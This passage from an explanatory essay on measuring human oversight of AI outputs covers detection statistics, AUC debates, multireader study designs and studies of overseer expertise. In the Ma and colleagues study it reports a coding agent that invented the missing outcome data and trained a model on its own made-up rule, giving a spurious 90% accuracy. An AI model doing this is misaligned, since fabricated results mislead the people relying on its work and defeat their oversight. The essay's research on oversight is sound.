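The models rejected at least 99% of the faulty recommendations on average, with or without a trace. But when the reviews did not indicate which restaurant they described, detailed traces raised the false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%. The criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.59, accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, and d' rose from 2.42 to 2.66. With so few misses, d' depends heavily on the correction for perfect scores, so the rise in false alarms is the more reliable result. The effect varied widely between models. One model from Alibaba rejected 58% of the correct recommendations without a trace and 96% with the most elaborate one, while two Claude models changed by 8 and 11 points. People might react to traces differently, perhaps by trusting them.

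An increase in flagging can also come with better discrimination. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts' d' rose by 0.36 after training, while the shift in c was small and not statistically significant. The training seems to have made them better at telling AI-generated images from real ones, although it showed them 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, which might have taught them to answer "AI" more often.

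### Finding the defect and acting on it

All of these measures treat an output as a single case, so the analyst who rejects the refund program because of its variable names gets credit for a catch. Scoring this way can make sense in medicine. In a study of radiologists who looked for polyps (growths that can become cancerous) in CT scans of the colon, Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014), in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, gave credit when the radiologist reported a polyp in a patient who had one, even if the radiologist had marked the wrong spot. A positive scan leads to an examination of the entire colon, which could still find the real polyp. But when the analyst rejects the program for its variable names, the names may be fixed and the defect left in place.

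*Free-response ROC* analysis scores the location as well. The overseer marks every place that looks wrong and rates how suspicious she is of each. A mark close enough to a real defect counts as a hit, and any other mark counts as false. Suppose she reviews 20 programs, ten of which contain one defect each. She marks the real defect in four of the defective programs, marks one harmless line in each of another three, and puts five marks on the sound programs. Her catch rate is 70% if researchers score whole programs but 40% if they score locations. She also made eight false marks, or 0.4 per program.

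Varying the minimum rating that counts as a mark traces a curve, as before, with the share of defects found on one axis and the number of false marks per case on the other. The number of false marks has no upper limit, so the area under this curve is not a probability. A common alternative, JAFROC, estimates the chance that a random defect gets a higher rating than the most suspicious false mark on a random case without defects. An unmarked defect gets the lowest possible rating. Radiologists use JAFROC, for example in *Qualitative analysis of small (≤2 cm) regenerative nodules, dysplastic nodules*, a study of liver scans.

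With text or code, researchers have to decide in advance how close a mark must be to the defect to count. A missing safeguard is especially hard to score this way, since there may be no line to mark. It may be better to compare the overseer's explanation with the key, as Recchia and colleagues did for the medical answers. Chen and colleagues similarly recorded whether a model that rejected a faulty recommendation named the requirement that the recommendation violated. It did in 98% of cases, so the high catch rate did not come just from rejecting nearly everything.

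An overseer who finds the defect still has to act on it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into monitoring and intervening, and note that intervening requires both understanding the problem and having the power to act. Monitoring and intervening need separate scores. The *EduPanel* experts flagged many of the planted errors but seldom revised their own ratings. Of the revisions they made after seeing a planted error, 17% moved the rating towards the wrong score.

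The experts had given their own ratings before they saw the AI's, so an expert who recognised a bad AI score and kept her own rating had probably done the right thing. To measure correction, researchers would have to let the overseer edit or reject the AI's output, then check whether the defect remains in the version she approves.

### The dispute over AUC

AUC does not depend on one threshold, so it seems ideal for comparing overseers or ways of checking. Metz considers ROC analysis the most comprehensive description of diagnostic accuracy because it shows every combination of catch rate and false-alarm rate that a test can provide. US regulators have favoured AUC for evaluating imaging software, so Mallett and colleagues had to use it, but they came to think it was the wrong measure for their study.

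Ten radiologists read scans from 107 patients, 60 of whom had polyps, with and without software that pointed out suspicious spots. They were supposed to score their confidence in each possible polyp from 1 to 100, giving low scores to spots that were probably harmless. But a normal colon has too many odd-looking spots to score them all, so the radiologists mostly scored what they believed were polyps, usually with high confidence. The statisticians assigned a zero to each patient for whom a radiologist had scored nothing. Zero became the most common score, and only 15% to 47% of the patients, depending on the radiologist, affected the shape of the curve.

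Radiologists also raised very few false alarms, with a median of two patients each without the software. The observed points were therefore bunched at one end of the ROC plot, and the statistical programs had to extrapolate the rest of the curve. For one radiologist, three standard methods gave AUCs of 0.74, 0.92 and 0.95, whereas the AUCs of two imaging tests typically differ by around 0.07 in published studies. For another, raising the confidence scores of two false alarms from 40 and 50 to 70 increased the AUC from 0.84 to 0.96. Greater confidence in a false alarm cannot be an improvement, so the increase must have come from the way the program fitted the curve.

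The choice of measure could also reverse the conclusion. With the software, one radiologist's catch rate rose by 22 points and the false-alarm rate by 11, but the AUC fell. Mallett and colleagues chose five of the ten radiologists to illustrate such problems, so their examples don't show how often the problems occur.

*Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (Halligan, Altman and Mallett, 2015) adds an objection that would apply even to well-behaved scores. AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, and does not account for how common the disease is or how harmful each kind of mistake is. In a survey the paper cites, patients and health professionals would have accepted 2,250 false alarms in bowel cancer screening to find one more cancer.

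The main argument for AUC is that catch rates and false-alarm rates often do not carry over from one study to the next. *Inference Based on Diagnostic Measures from Studies of New Imaging Devices* compares three studies of the same breast imaging device. When radiologists used the device in addition to ordinary mammography, their catch rate fell by 7 points in one study and rose by 1 and 8 points in the other two. The AUC rose by 7 points in all three. Signal detection theory would predict this pattern if radiologists adopted different thresholds in different studies.

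*The Reproducibility of Changes in Diagnostic Figures of Merit*, which cites Halligan and colleagues, extends the comparison to 20 laboratory and clinical studies of breast imaging. Relative changes in AUC and in *expected utility*, which subtracts a weighted false-alarm rate from the catch rate, were broadly consistent between the laboratory and the clinic, whereas changes in catch rates and false-alarm rates were not. A measure can therefore account for how serious each kind of mistake is and still be reproducible.

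Some evidence also suggests that confidence scales need not distort how people judge. In *Binary and multi-category ratings in a laboratory observer performance study*, radiologists' yes-or-no decisions lay, on average, close to the ROC curves from their own ratings.

For AI oversight, the better measure probably depends on the task. Reviewers who give an opinion on every short answer, as the *EduPanel* experts did, can supply a useful range of ratings. But a reviewer searching a long program for bugs is more like the radiologists looking for polyps, and may have nothing to rate if she finds nothing. Researchers can ask for a decision as well as a rating, and check how the ratings are distributed before relying on an AUC.

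To decide whether a change in the way of checking is worthwhile, they also need to weigh the two kinds of mistake. Halligan and colleagues propose *net benefit*:

Net benefit = change in catch rate − (change in false-alarm rate) × (1/W) × (1 − p)/p

Here p is the share of outputs that are defective, and W is the number of extra false alarms that one extra catch is worth. Suppose the reluctant overseer in the earlier table becomes neutral, which raises her catch rate by 27 points and her false-alarm rate by 19. The change is worthwhile if W is at least about 3 when 20% of outputs are defective, or at least about 13 when only 5% are.

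## Analysing many overseers and many cases together

An MRMC study can collect many judgements from fairly few people and outputs. Suppose 20 overseers each judge the same 50 defective programs and catch half of the defects overall. The resulting 1,000 judgements contain much less information than if 1,000 people had each judged a different program.

To see why, suppose all 20 overseers caught the same 25 defects and missed the same 25. The last 19 overseers would have added no information about the programs. If instead ten overseers caught every defect and ten caught none, the study would contain 20 useful observations, one per overseer, however many programs it used.

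Real data fall between these extremes. In a simple model, the variance of the overall catch rate is

V(outputs)/50 + V(overseers)/20 + V(rest)/1,000

V(outputs) is the variance that comes from some defects being easier to catch than others, V(overseers) is the variance that comes from differences in skill or threshold, and V(rest) is the variance specific to single judgements. When the catch rate is 50%, the three add up to 0.25. Suppose that outputs account for 30% of this total, overseers for 10% and the rest for 60%. The variance of the catch rate is then 0.0015 + 0.00125 + 0.00015 = 0.0029, and the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 61%.

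A researcher who treated the judgements as independent would calculate 0.25/1,000 = 0.00025 and report an interval of 47% to 53%. In this example, the 1,000 judgements give about as much information as 86 independent ones. Recruiting more overseers would reduce the uncertainty only slightly, because more than half of it comes from having just 50 programs.

### Who and what the result applies to

The right interval depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) gives an example with seven radiologists and 148 patients. If the result has to hold for new radiologists and new patients, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC between two kinds of scan. The chance is 90% if the result only has to hold for the same seven radiologists with new patients, and 94.5% if it only has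 to hold for the same 148 patients with new radiologists.

A company with four permanent reviewers could reasonably limit its question to those four, but it would need to include outputs beyond the test set because the AI system will keep producing new ones. Hillis and Schartz complain that researchers too often fail to state which people and cases their conclusions cover.

### Which overseers judge which outputs

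In a *fully crossed* design, the usual one in imaging studies, every overseer judges every output in every condition. A skilled overseer or an easy output then raises the scores in every condition, so neither distorts the comparison.

Its weakness is that people see each output more than once. If the analyst discovers the missing parcels when she reads the refund program alone, she will look for them when she reads it again with an AI assistant, and researchers will wrongly attribute the discovery to the assistant. Radiology researchers try to prevent this by leaving a gap between readings, often of at least a month according to Mallett and colleagues. Of the 51 studies that Dendumrongsup and colleagues reviewed, 26 had a gap, ranging from three hours to two months with a median of four weeks. In another 17, the radiologists read the cases in all conditions in one sitting.

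Researchers also shuffle the cases and *counterbalance* the conditions by starting half the overseers with one and half with the other. Practice and fatigue then affect both conditions about equally. Only 20 of the 51 studies clearly varied the order of the conditions.

A month is probably long enough for X-rays, which are hard to remember. In *Memory for Previously Viewed Radiographs and the Effect of Prior Knowledge*, Haygood, Liu and colleagues showed 13 radiologists two sets of 40 chest X-rays. There were 60 different images in all, so 20 must have appeared twice. The radiologists distinguished old images from new ones with 60.7% accuracy, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Warning them about the memory test beforehand made no difference. But someone who has worked out why a program loses orders may well remember it for longer than a month.

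Hillis and Schartz cover the fully crossed design and four alternatives. The last column of this table lists suggested uses for each in AI oversight.

| Design | Who judges what | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | Every overseer judges every output in both conditions | Outputs that people soon forget |
| Overseers nested in condition | Every output appears in both conditions, but each overseer works in only one | Testing a training course, which people cannot unlearn |
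| Outputs nested in condition | Every overseer works in both conditions, but each output appears in only one | Live conversations that nobody can repeat |
| Outputs nested in overseer | Each overseer has her own outputs and judges them in both conditions | Programs that automatic tests can check cheaply |
| Split-plot | Each group of overseers has its own outputs, and everyone in the group judges all of them in both conditions | Long outputs, when nobody has time to judge them all |

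Giving each condition its own overseers requires more overseers and more readings. In the example from Hillis and Schartz, a fully crossed study needs eight radiologists and 134 patients, or 2,144 readings, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study with separate radiologists for each kind of scan needs 20 radiologists and 135 patients, or 2,700 readings. Researchers sometimes combine the designs, as in *Clinical Performance of Contrast-Enhanced Mammography Versus Breast MRI*, where the same four readers judged two kinds of mammogram and four other readers judged the MRI scans of the same patients.

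The split-plot design can save work. Chen, Gong and Gallas (2018), in *Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies*, show mathematically that it is more precise than a fully crossed design with the same number of readers and readings. However, it needs more cases with a verified answer, and verifying them may be cheap for programs but very expensive for legal memos.

No design that shows each output to the same person twice solves the memory problem. A researcher can avoid it by dividing the outputs into two sets, A and B. Half of the overseers judge set A without help and set B with an assistant, and the other half do the reverse. Every output then appears in both conditions, but no overseer sees it twice.

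### The Obuchowski–Rockette model

A catch rate averages one result per defective output, but an AUC compares defective outputs with sound ones, so a single output has no AUC. Hillis, a statistician at the University of Iowa, points out that the usual models for data with several sources of variation therefore can't be used for AUCs, because they require a separate result for every person on every case.

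In 1995 Obuchowski and Rockette proposed a model of the overseers' scores themselves:

θ(i, j) = μ + τ(i) + R(j) + τR(i, j) + ε(i, j)

Here θ(i, j) is the score of overseer j in condition i. It can be an AUC, a catch rate or another measure. The terms on the right are:

- μ, the overall average.
- τ(i), the effect of condition i on the average overseer, which is what the study is trying to find out.
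- R(j), how much better or worse overseer j is than average.
- τR(i, j), the interaction. An AI assistant might help a novice a great deal and an expert not at all, and this term allows for that.
- ε(i, j), the error. It is the gap between the overseer's score on this test set and her average over many similar test sets.

An ordinary analysis of variance would assume that the errors are independent. They cannot be independent here, because a test set with unusually subtle defects lowers everybody's score at once. Obuchowski and Rockette therefore allow three covariances, which measure how far two errors tend to rise and fall together:

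| Covariance | The two scores come from | What the scores share |
|---|---|---|
| Cov1 | The same overseer in different conditions | The outputs and the overseer's blind spots |
| Cov2 | Different overseers in the same condition | The outputs and the way the condition makes some of them easier or harder |
| Cov3 | Different overseers in different conditions | The outputs only |

Cov1 and Cov2 should each be at least as large as Cov3, since the scores have more in common.

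Now take the difference between the average scores of J overseers in two conditions. The skill terms cancel because the same people work in both, and the variance of the difference is

(2/J) × [var(interaction) + var(error) − Cov1 + (J − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

Cov1 appears with a minus sign because a test set that happens to be hard for an overseer lowers both of her scores, and the shared part of that effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Cov2 − Cov3 comes from pairs of different overseers. It is positive when some outputs are easier to judge in one condition than in the other. For example, an assistant might explain arithmetic errors well but overlook missing data, so the comparison depends on how many defects of each type happen to be in the test set. That mix affects all the overseers, so adding more of them does not average out its effect.

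*Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* (Hillis, 2023) gives the same formula with correlations in place of covariances. The formula also reproduces a published result. Five radiologists looked for tears in the wall of the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan, in 114 patients, and their average AUCs were 0.941 and 0.897. Hillis and Schartz report an interaction variance of 0.00020, an error variance of 0.00080, and covariances of 0.00035, 0.00034 and 0.00024. With these values, the standard error is about 0.021 and the 95% interval for the difference is 0.044 plus or minus 0.044, which agrees with the published interval from just below zero to 0.088.

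### A worked example

Suppose that a pilot study of overseers produced the following invented values: interaction variance 0.0005, error variance 0.0020, Cov1 0.0008, Cov2 0.0008 and Cov3 0.0006. For ten overseers, the variance of the difference in AUC is

(2/10) × [0.0005 + 0.0020 − 0.0008 + 9 × 0.0002] = 0.0007

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.026. The next table shows the same calculation for other numbers of overseers and for a test set twice as large. Doubling the number of outputs halves the error variance and the covariances but does not change the interaction variance.

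| Overseers | Standard error, original test set | Standard error, twice as many outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| No limit | 0.020 | 0.014 |

With the original test set, adding overseers cannot bring the standard error below 0.020. Ten overseers judging twice as many outputs would give about the same standard error as an unlimited number judging the original outputs. Recruiting ten more overseers would take the same number of judgements as doubling the test set, but would reduce the standard error by only half as much.

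A common shortcut is to calculate each overseer's AUC in both conditions and run a paired t-test on the differences. This treats the outputs as fixed, so the standard error omits the variation that comes from which outputs were sampled, which all the overseers share. For the invented values, the standard error would be about 0.017 with ten overseers and 0.012 with twenty. It would approach zero as more overseers were added, so a study with hundreds of participants could report a very precise result that would not hold for another set of outputs.

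The table below uses the same values to show how much the design matters. In each row, ten overseers make the same number of judgements. The calculation sets the covariance between two scores from different outputs to zero.

| Design | Outputs needed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | Original number | 0.026 |
| Split-plot, two groups of five | Twice as many | 0.022 |
| Two halves that swap sets A and B | Twice as many | 0.023 |
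| Set A in one condition and set B in the other, for everyone | Twice as many | 0.044 |

Using different outputs in each condition is a bad choice unless it is unavoidable, because one set may be harder. Swapping the sets between conditions is almost as precise as the split-plot design and removes the memory problem, so it is attractive for programs and reports.

### The jackknife and Gallas's method

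The error variance and the covariances have to be estimated from the data. One way to do this is the *jackknife*, which recalculates the score leaving out each output in turn. If the score changes a lot depending on which output is missing, it would probably change a lot on a new test set too.

Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz had already built a complete method on this idea in 1992. They gave every output a *pseudovalue* for each overseer and condition:

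pseudovalue = c × (score with all c outputs) − (c − 1) × (score without this output)

Suppose an overseer's AUC is 0.800 on 50 outputs. If it falls to 0.796 when one output is left out, that output's pseudovalue is 50 × 0.800 − 49 × 0.796 = 0.996. An output whose removal raises the AUC to 0.804 has a pseudovalue of 0.604. For a catch rate, the pseudovalue is 1 for a defect the overseer caught and 0 for one she missed. An analysis of variance can then treat the pseudovalues as separate results for each overseer, condition and output. Researchers still use the method. One example is *Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions*, a study of dental X-rays that left out each of 56 cases in turn.

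Critics object that pseudovalues are not really separate results, since each one depends on the whole data set. Chakraborty, in *Chapter 20 Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis*, part of an online textbook, argues that the method is justified for an AUC computed directly from the ratings, without a fitted curve, but not for other measures. The objection matters little in practice, because Hillis, Obuchowski and colleagues (2005) show in *A comparison of the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz and Obuchowski-Rockette methods* that the two methods give identical results if they use the same accuracy measure, covariance estimation method and degrees of freedom. The Obuchowski–Rockette method has a firmer theoretical basis, and statisticians have extended it to all five designs.

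Gallas, of the US Food and Drug Administration, starts from the fact that an AUC is an average over pairs of one defective and one sound output. Two pairs may share an overseer, a defective output or a sound output, and Gallas's method directly estimates how much each kind of overlap adds to the variance. *Lesion detection in digital breast tomosynthesis* applied this method using free software from the same agency.

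Hillis and Schartz acknowledge that Gallas's method makes it easy to plan a study with a different proportion of defective cases from the pilot's. But the method works only for measures that have this kind of averaging structure.

It can also fail when two conditions are nearly identical, such as two versions of the same interface. Hillis simulated two identical conditions with three readers and 50 cases, and the estimated variance was negative in about 10% of the samples, which makes a test impossible. With ten readers and 100 cases, this happened in about 0.3% of the samples. The current Obuchowski–Rockette method avoids the problem by replacing a negative estimate of Cov2 − Cov3 with zero.

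### Choosing the number of overseers and outputs

To plan a study, a researcher chooses the smallest difference that would matter in practice and the chance she wants of detecting it, usually at least 80%. She takes the variances and covariances from a pilot study, then calculates how many cases she needs for each possible number of readers. If none of the combinations is feasible, she has to accept a larger minimum difference or a lower chance of detecting it.

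For a difference of 0.05 in AUC, and with the variances from the aorta study, Hillis and Schartz obtain these combinations:

| Readers | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 |
| 5 | 213 |
| 6 | 170 |
| 7 | 148 |
| 8 | 134 |

Three readers are too few because adding cases cannot show how other readers would respond to the two kinds of scan. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any study meant to generalise to new readers.

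The invented oversight example instead has too few outputs. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 requires a standard error of roughly 0.018, but with the original test set the standard error cannot fall below 0.020, however many overseers are added. Reaching 0.018 would take roughly three times as many outputs with ten overseers, or about twice as many with twenty.

A study should be large enough to detect the smallest difference that would matter in practice, even if the pilot found a larger one. If a difference of 0.03 would justify buying the assistant, a study designed to detect the pilot's 0.08 could easily miss a useful improvement. Hillis and Schartz also advise researchers to report the 95% interval afterwards, and not just whether the difference was significant. With an interval from −0.01 to 0.09, the assistant could be useless or very helpful, while an interval from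 −0.01 to 0.01 practically rules out a benefit worth having.

A researcher may want to know whether a cheaper way of checking is nearly as good as the current one. To find out, they choose a margin, such as 0.03, and test whether the cheaper way is worse by less than that. A small margin requires a large study, and it is easy to underestimate how large because "no worse" sounds like a modest claim.

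Without a pilot, a researcher has to guess the variances. The interaction variance is the easiest to think about because it is half the variance of the overseers' true gains from one condition over the other. If the middle 95% of those gains span a range w, the interaction variance is about (w/3.92)²/2. The invented example's value of 0.0005 corresponds to a range of about 0.12, so the assistant could improve one person's AUC by 0.10 and reduce another's by 0.02.

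For the error variance of an AUC, Obuchowski proposed an approximation:

var(error) = (0.0099/n) × exp(−a²/2) × [5a² + 8 + (a² + 8)/R]

Here n is the number of defective cases, R is the number of sound cases for each defective one, and a is √2 × z(AUC). For the aorta study, the formula gives a variance 36% higher than the variance estimated from the data, so a study planned with it would have been somewhat larger than necessary.

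The correlations are harder to guess. In 20 imaging comparisons, the correlation between the errors of the same reader in two conditions (Cov1 divided by the error variance) ranged from 0.35 to 0.59. Those comparisons all used the same 529 cases and one of two groups of six readers, so the range could be wider elsewhere. Hillis and Schartz note that researchers rarely publish their estimates. Teams that run oversight studies with this method could greatly help later teams by publishing theirs.

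### Testing the analysis on simulated data

A statistical test at the 5% level should report a difference between two equally good conditions about 5% of the time. Researchers can check this by simulating data in which the conditions are equally good. Roe and Metz published the standard method for doing so in 1997.

Their model simulates a suspicion rating for every combination of overseer, condition and output. It starts from a baseline that is higher for defective outputs, then adds random amounts for the overseer, the output, and their combinations with each other and with the condition, plus noise. A researcher generates thousands of such data sets, analyses each as if it were real, and counts how often the analysis finds a difference.

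This kind of check exposed a serious fault in the original Obuchowski–Rockette test. Chakraborty recalls running it on 2,000 simulated studies in which the conditions were equal. It should have reported a difference in about 100 of them, but it never did. The original test assumed too few *degrees of freedom*, a number that determines how large a difference has to be, relative to its standard error, before it counts as significant. Around 2004 Hillis suggested a different formula:

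degrees of freedom = (J − 1) × [(M + J × (Cov2 − Cov3)) / M]²

M is the interaction mean square, which measures how much the difference between two conditions varies across overseers. In the invented example with ten overseers, M would be about 0.0015, and the degrees of freedom would rise from 9 to 49. With this correction, the analysis found a difference in 5% of Chakraborty's simulated studies. Later simulations by Hillis, with three to ten readers and 50 or 100 cases, gave average rates between 4.1% and 6.4%, and the rates were highest for three readers.

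A simulation is informative only if the simulated data resemble real data. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* (Hillis, Smith and Chen, 2022) gives a procedure for finding settings that reproduce a real study's average AUCs, variances and covariances. The procedure does not guarantee that the simulated ROC curves will look like the real ones. The model's ratings follow smooth bell curves, whereas people searching long programs for bugs may give most programs the lowest possible rating, as the radiologists looking for polyps did. Researchers who expect such ratings should simulate them as well.

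### Mixed models, the bootstrap and what oversight studies do

Studies of people overseeing AI more often use crossed mixed-effects models or a cluster bootstrap. A mixed model predicts each separate judgement:

log-odds of a flag = baseline + condition + overseer + output + (overseer × condition) + (output × condition)

The condition has a fixed effect, and the terms for overseers and outputs are random draws from wider populations. When fitted only to defective outputs, the model estimates how the condition changes the catch rate. To estimate d', the researcher can also include sound outputs, add a term for whether the output is defective, and use z-scores instead of log-odds. The coefficient on the new term is then d' for a typical overseer.

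Researchers often leave out the last two terms to make the model easier to fit. The overseer × condition term corresponds to the interaction in the Obuchowski–Rockette model, and the output × condition term corresponds to Cov2 − Cov3. Leaving them out amounts to assuming that the assistant helps every overseer equally on every output, and if that is false, the model's intervals are too narrow.

Mixed models are useful when each person judges only a few outputs. The ten test puzzles per person in Benk and Miller's experiment are too few to calculate a meaningful AUC for each person, but a mixed model can combine sparse judgements from hundreds of people. Its main drawback is that the results are in log-odds, so the researcher has to convert them into catch rates. *Generalized linear mixed models for multi-reader multi-case studies of diagnostic tests* presents such models as an alternative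 to the Obuchowski–Rockette method in imaging.

A single study can also use both approaches. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, each radiologist gave every case a suspicion score and a yes-or-no decision about recalling the patient. The researchers analysed the AUCs with the Obuchowski–Rockette method and the decisions with mixed models. Oversight studies could use the same design.

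A cluster bootstrap makes fewer assumptions. It draws overseers at random from the study, with replacement, keeps all of each one's judgements, and recalculates the result. The spread of the results over thousands of repetitions gives the interval. Redrawing only the overseers, however, gives an interval that does not apply to new outputs. For the 20 overseers and 50 programs at the start of this section, it would run from about 43% to 57%, instead of the correct 39% to 61%. Redrawing the outputs as well fixes this but counts the noise in single judgements more than once, so the interval becomes slightly too wide. Hillis and Schartz mention such biases and say that imaging researchers rarely use the bootstrap for a whole analysis.

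There is no known full MRMC analysis of people checking general AI text or code. The closest studies are of clinicians who use AI, and *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes these as a common way to evaluate medical imaging AI. However, the clinicians in these studies judge a scan with the AI's help rather than approve or reject the AI's output.

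A rough calculation suggests that the missing analysis could more than double the width of the AUC interval in *EduPanel*. Obuchowski's formula reproduces that interval, 0.74 to 0.80, if all 1,272 judgements are treated as independent. But the 12 experts judged the same 106 AI scores. If their errors were as strongly correlated as those of different radiologists reading the same kind of scan in the aorta study (0.43), the interval for those 12 experts on new AI scores would be about 0.69 to 0.85. An interval for new experts would be wider still.

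## How expertise affects detection

Several kinds of expertise could have stopped the analyst from approving the faulty refund program. Someone with knowledge of the subject, such as a colleague who handles refunds every day, would know that lost parcels have no delivery date and might have looked for them straight away. Someone skilled at checking, such as an auditor, might have compared the number of orders going into the program with the number coming out, even without knowing anything about parcels. Someone with experience of AI tools, such as a person who had used many coding agents, might have learned from earlier failures to look for dropped records.

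Studies rarely separate subject knowledge from practice at checking because the two tend to come together. A radiologist with 20 years of practice knows more about tumours than a trainee does, and has also spent much longer checking other people's reports. If she catches more of an AI system's mistakes, either could be the reason. The difference matters to anyone who hires or trains overseers, because a short course can teach checking methods, such as reconciling totals, but not medicine.

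### Knowing the subject is not enough

In 2025 Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, which they could edit before "sending." Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the serious errors in four of the drafts. One had a typo in the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not address urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

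Between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal properly with each error, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. That is a catch rate of 25% to 35%. Only one physician corrected all four errors.

Medical Economics reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine people, sent the faulty drafts without any edits. So for each error, another four to eight physicians edited the draft but left the error in.

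Physicians learn to recognise blood clots and ketoacidosis, so ignorance probably doesn't explain most of these misses. But all the participants had medical training, so the study cannot show how much it helped. The study also used only four faulty drafts, and the catch rate might be quite different for other errors.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 professionals with different amounts of knowledge at a large technology company: five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. Each had 30 minutes to build a model with an AI coding agent to predict which employees will leave a company.

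The task came from a real hiring test, and its instructions stated that the data did not record who had left. The agent usually invented the missing information from the other data, for instance by marking people who worked long evenings as likely leavers. It then trained a model to predict those invented departures from the same working hours. The model seemed to be about 90% accurate, but it had only learned the rule that the agent had made up.

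Fifteen participants managed to train a model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. Four of the six experts who trained a model (67%) and seven of the nine novices (78%) produced a flawed one, and none of them noticed the flaw.

The study classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices. Only two participants, both data scientists in the expert group, showed that they understood the problem when the researchers questioned them about their work. This is weak evidence that expertise helps, because two people picked at random from the 20 would both be experts about one time in seven.

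The study based its measure of expertise on participants' self-ratings of seven data-science skills. For each skill, they reported their years of experience, their confidence, and how often they used it without AI and with AI. A quarter of the score therefore reflects experience with AI tools, and none of it measures skill at checking. Seven of the eight experts also had relatively high trust in AI, so the study could not tell whether that trust offset any extra care that came from their knowledge.

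The experts varied widely in how they used their knowledge. Four of the eight steered the agent's method and criticised its work in detail, which no novice did. Another, a data scientist with more than ten years in the role, handed the task to three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," he said. When the researchers asked participants how their own models worked, at least one expert got full marks, but three scored zero. No novice scored above 60%.

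Careful reading did little to help people who lacked subject knowledge. One designer kept going through the agent's output while admitting, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". Subject knowledge seems necessary for detecting a flaw like this one, but it helps only people who stay involved enough to use it.

### Defects in the wording and defects in the evidence

The same 20 people then spent 30 minutes on two tasks without AI. They edited a plan for a different analysis, then read a notebook (a document that combines code, results and explanations) and wrote a critique of it. The analysis was meant to show which employees used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and whether using it correlated with time spent on meetings and email. Ma and colleagues had planted eight defects, five of which appeared in both documents.

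| Planted defect | Caught in the plan | Caught in the notebook | Caught in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who don't use Copilot are removed from the data | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Days of use are the only measure of adoption | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| Employees are grouped only by department, not by seniority | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| A bar chart of correlations is the main exhibit for managers | 4 | 4 | 8 |
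| Any correlation above 0.3 counts as a conclusion | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| The chart's scale makes tiny correlations look large | Not present | 3 | 3 |
| The code does not do what the text describes | Not present | 0 | 0 |
| The write-up never mentions that the correlations are almost zero | Not present | 0 | 0 |

Participants caught 51% of the first five defects, which a reader can find by thinking about what the document says. They caught 5% of the last three, which require comparing a claim with the code, the numbers or the chart.

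Part of this contrast comes from the design, since participants had two chances to catch the first five defects and only one to catch the others. In the notebook alone, they caught 28% of the defects stated in the text, which is still more than five times the rate for the others. The 28% may be too low, because someone who had already objected to a defect in the plan might not have repeated the objection.

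The last defect in the table shows that readers can easily miss a gap between a claim and its evidence. Copilot use had practically no correlation with hours of meetings or email (about −0.005). The write-up explained what a high or a negative correlation would have meant, but nobody pointed out that the analysis had found neither.

Removing the employees who don't use Copilot is similar to skipping the parcels that never arrived. Fourteen people noticed the removal, but it was written explicitly in the plan. The refund program's output has no message about skipped orders, so the analyst has to compare the output with the original list to find them.

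Ma and colleagues do not report these catches separately for experts and novices, but the totals limit what each group could have caught. When nobody caught a defect, all eight experts missed it, so experts can miss defects that lie in the evidence. Even if every expert noticed the removed employees, at least six of the 12 novices must have noticed too, so novices can catch some defects that are stated in the text. Eight experts are too few to show how often experts miss such defects, since a true catch rate of about 30% could plausibly produce no catches among them.

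The scoring has weaknesses too. One researcher decided what counted as a catch, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a bar chart is a defect. Participants could also raise as many objections as they liked without a penalty for false alarms.

A large part of checking well is comparing claims with their evidence, which people might be able to learn separately from the subject. Researchers could test this by teaching a checking routine to a random half of the participants. The closest evidence so far is the training described earlier, which raised intelligence analysts' d'. But those analysts were distinguishing AI-generated images from real ones, a different task from finding a defect in an argument or a program.

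An older experiment also suggests that people need less expertise to find errors in wording. *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (Radiological Society of North America, 2024) describes how Gertz and colleagues planted 150 errors in 100 hospital reports and mixed these with 100 unaltered reports. Six radiologists then looked for the errors, which included omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right.

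The two senior radiologists caught 89% of the errors on average. The two attending physicians, who had finished their specialist training, caught 80%, the same as the two residents, who were still in training. The better of the two seniors caught 94.7%, so the other must have caught about 84%, only four points more than the residents' average. Most of the seniors' advantage came from one person. Some of these errors, such as spelling mistakes, take little medical knowledge to spot, which may be why the residents did so well.

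### Experience and wrong suggestions from AI

Experience seems to matter more when a person could correct an AI system's wrong answer by examining the case herself. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

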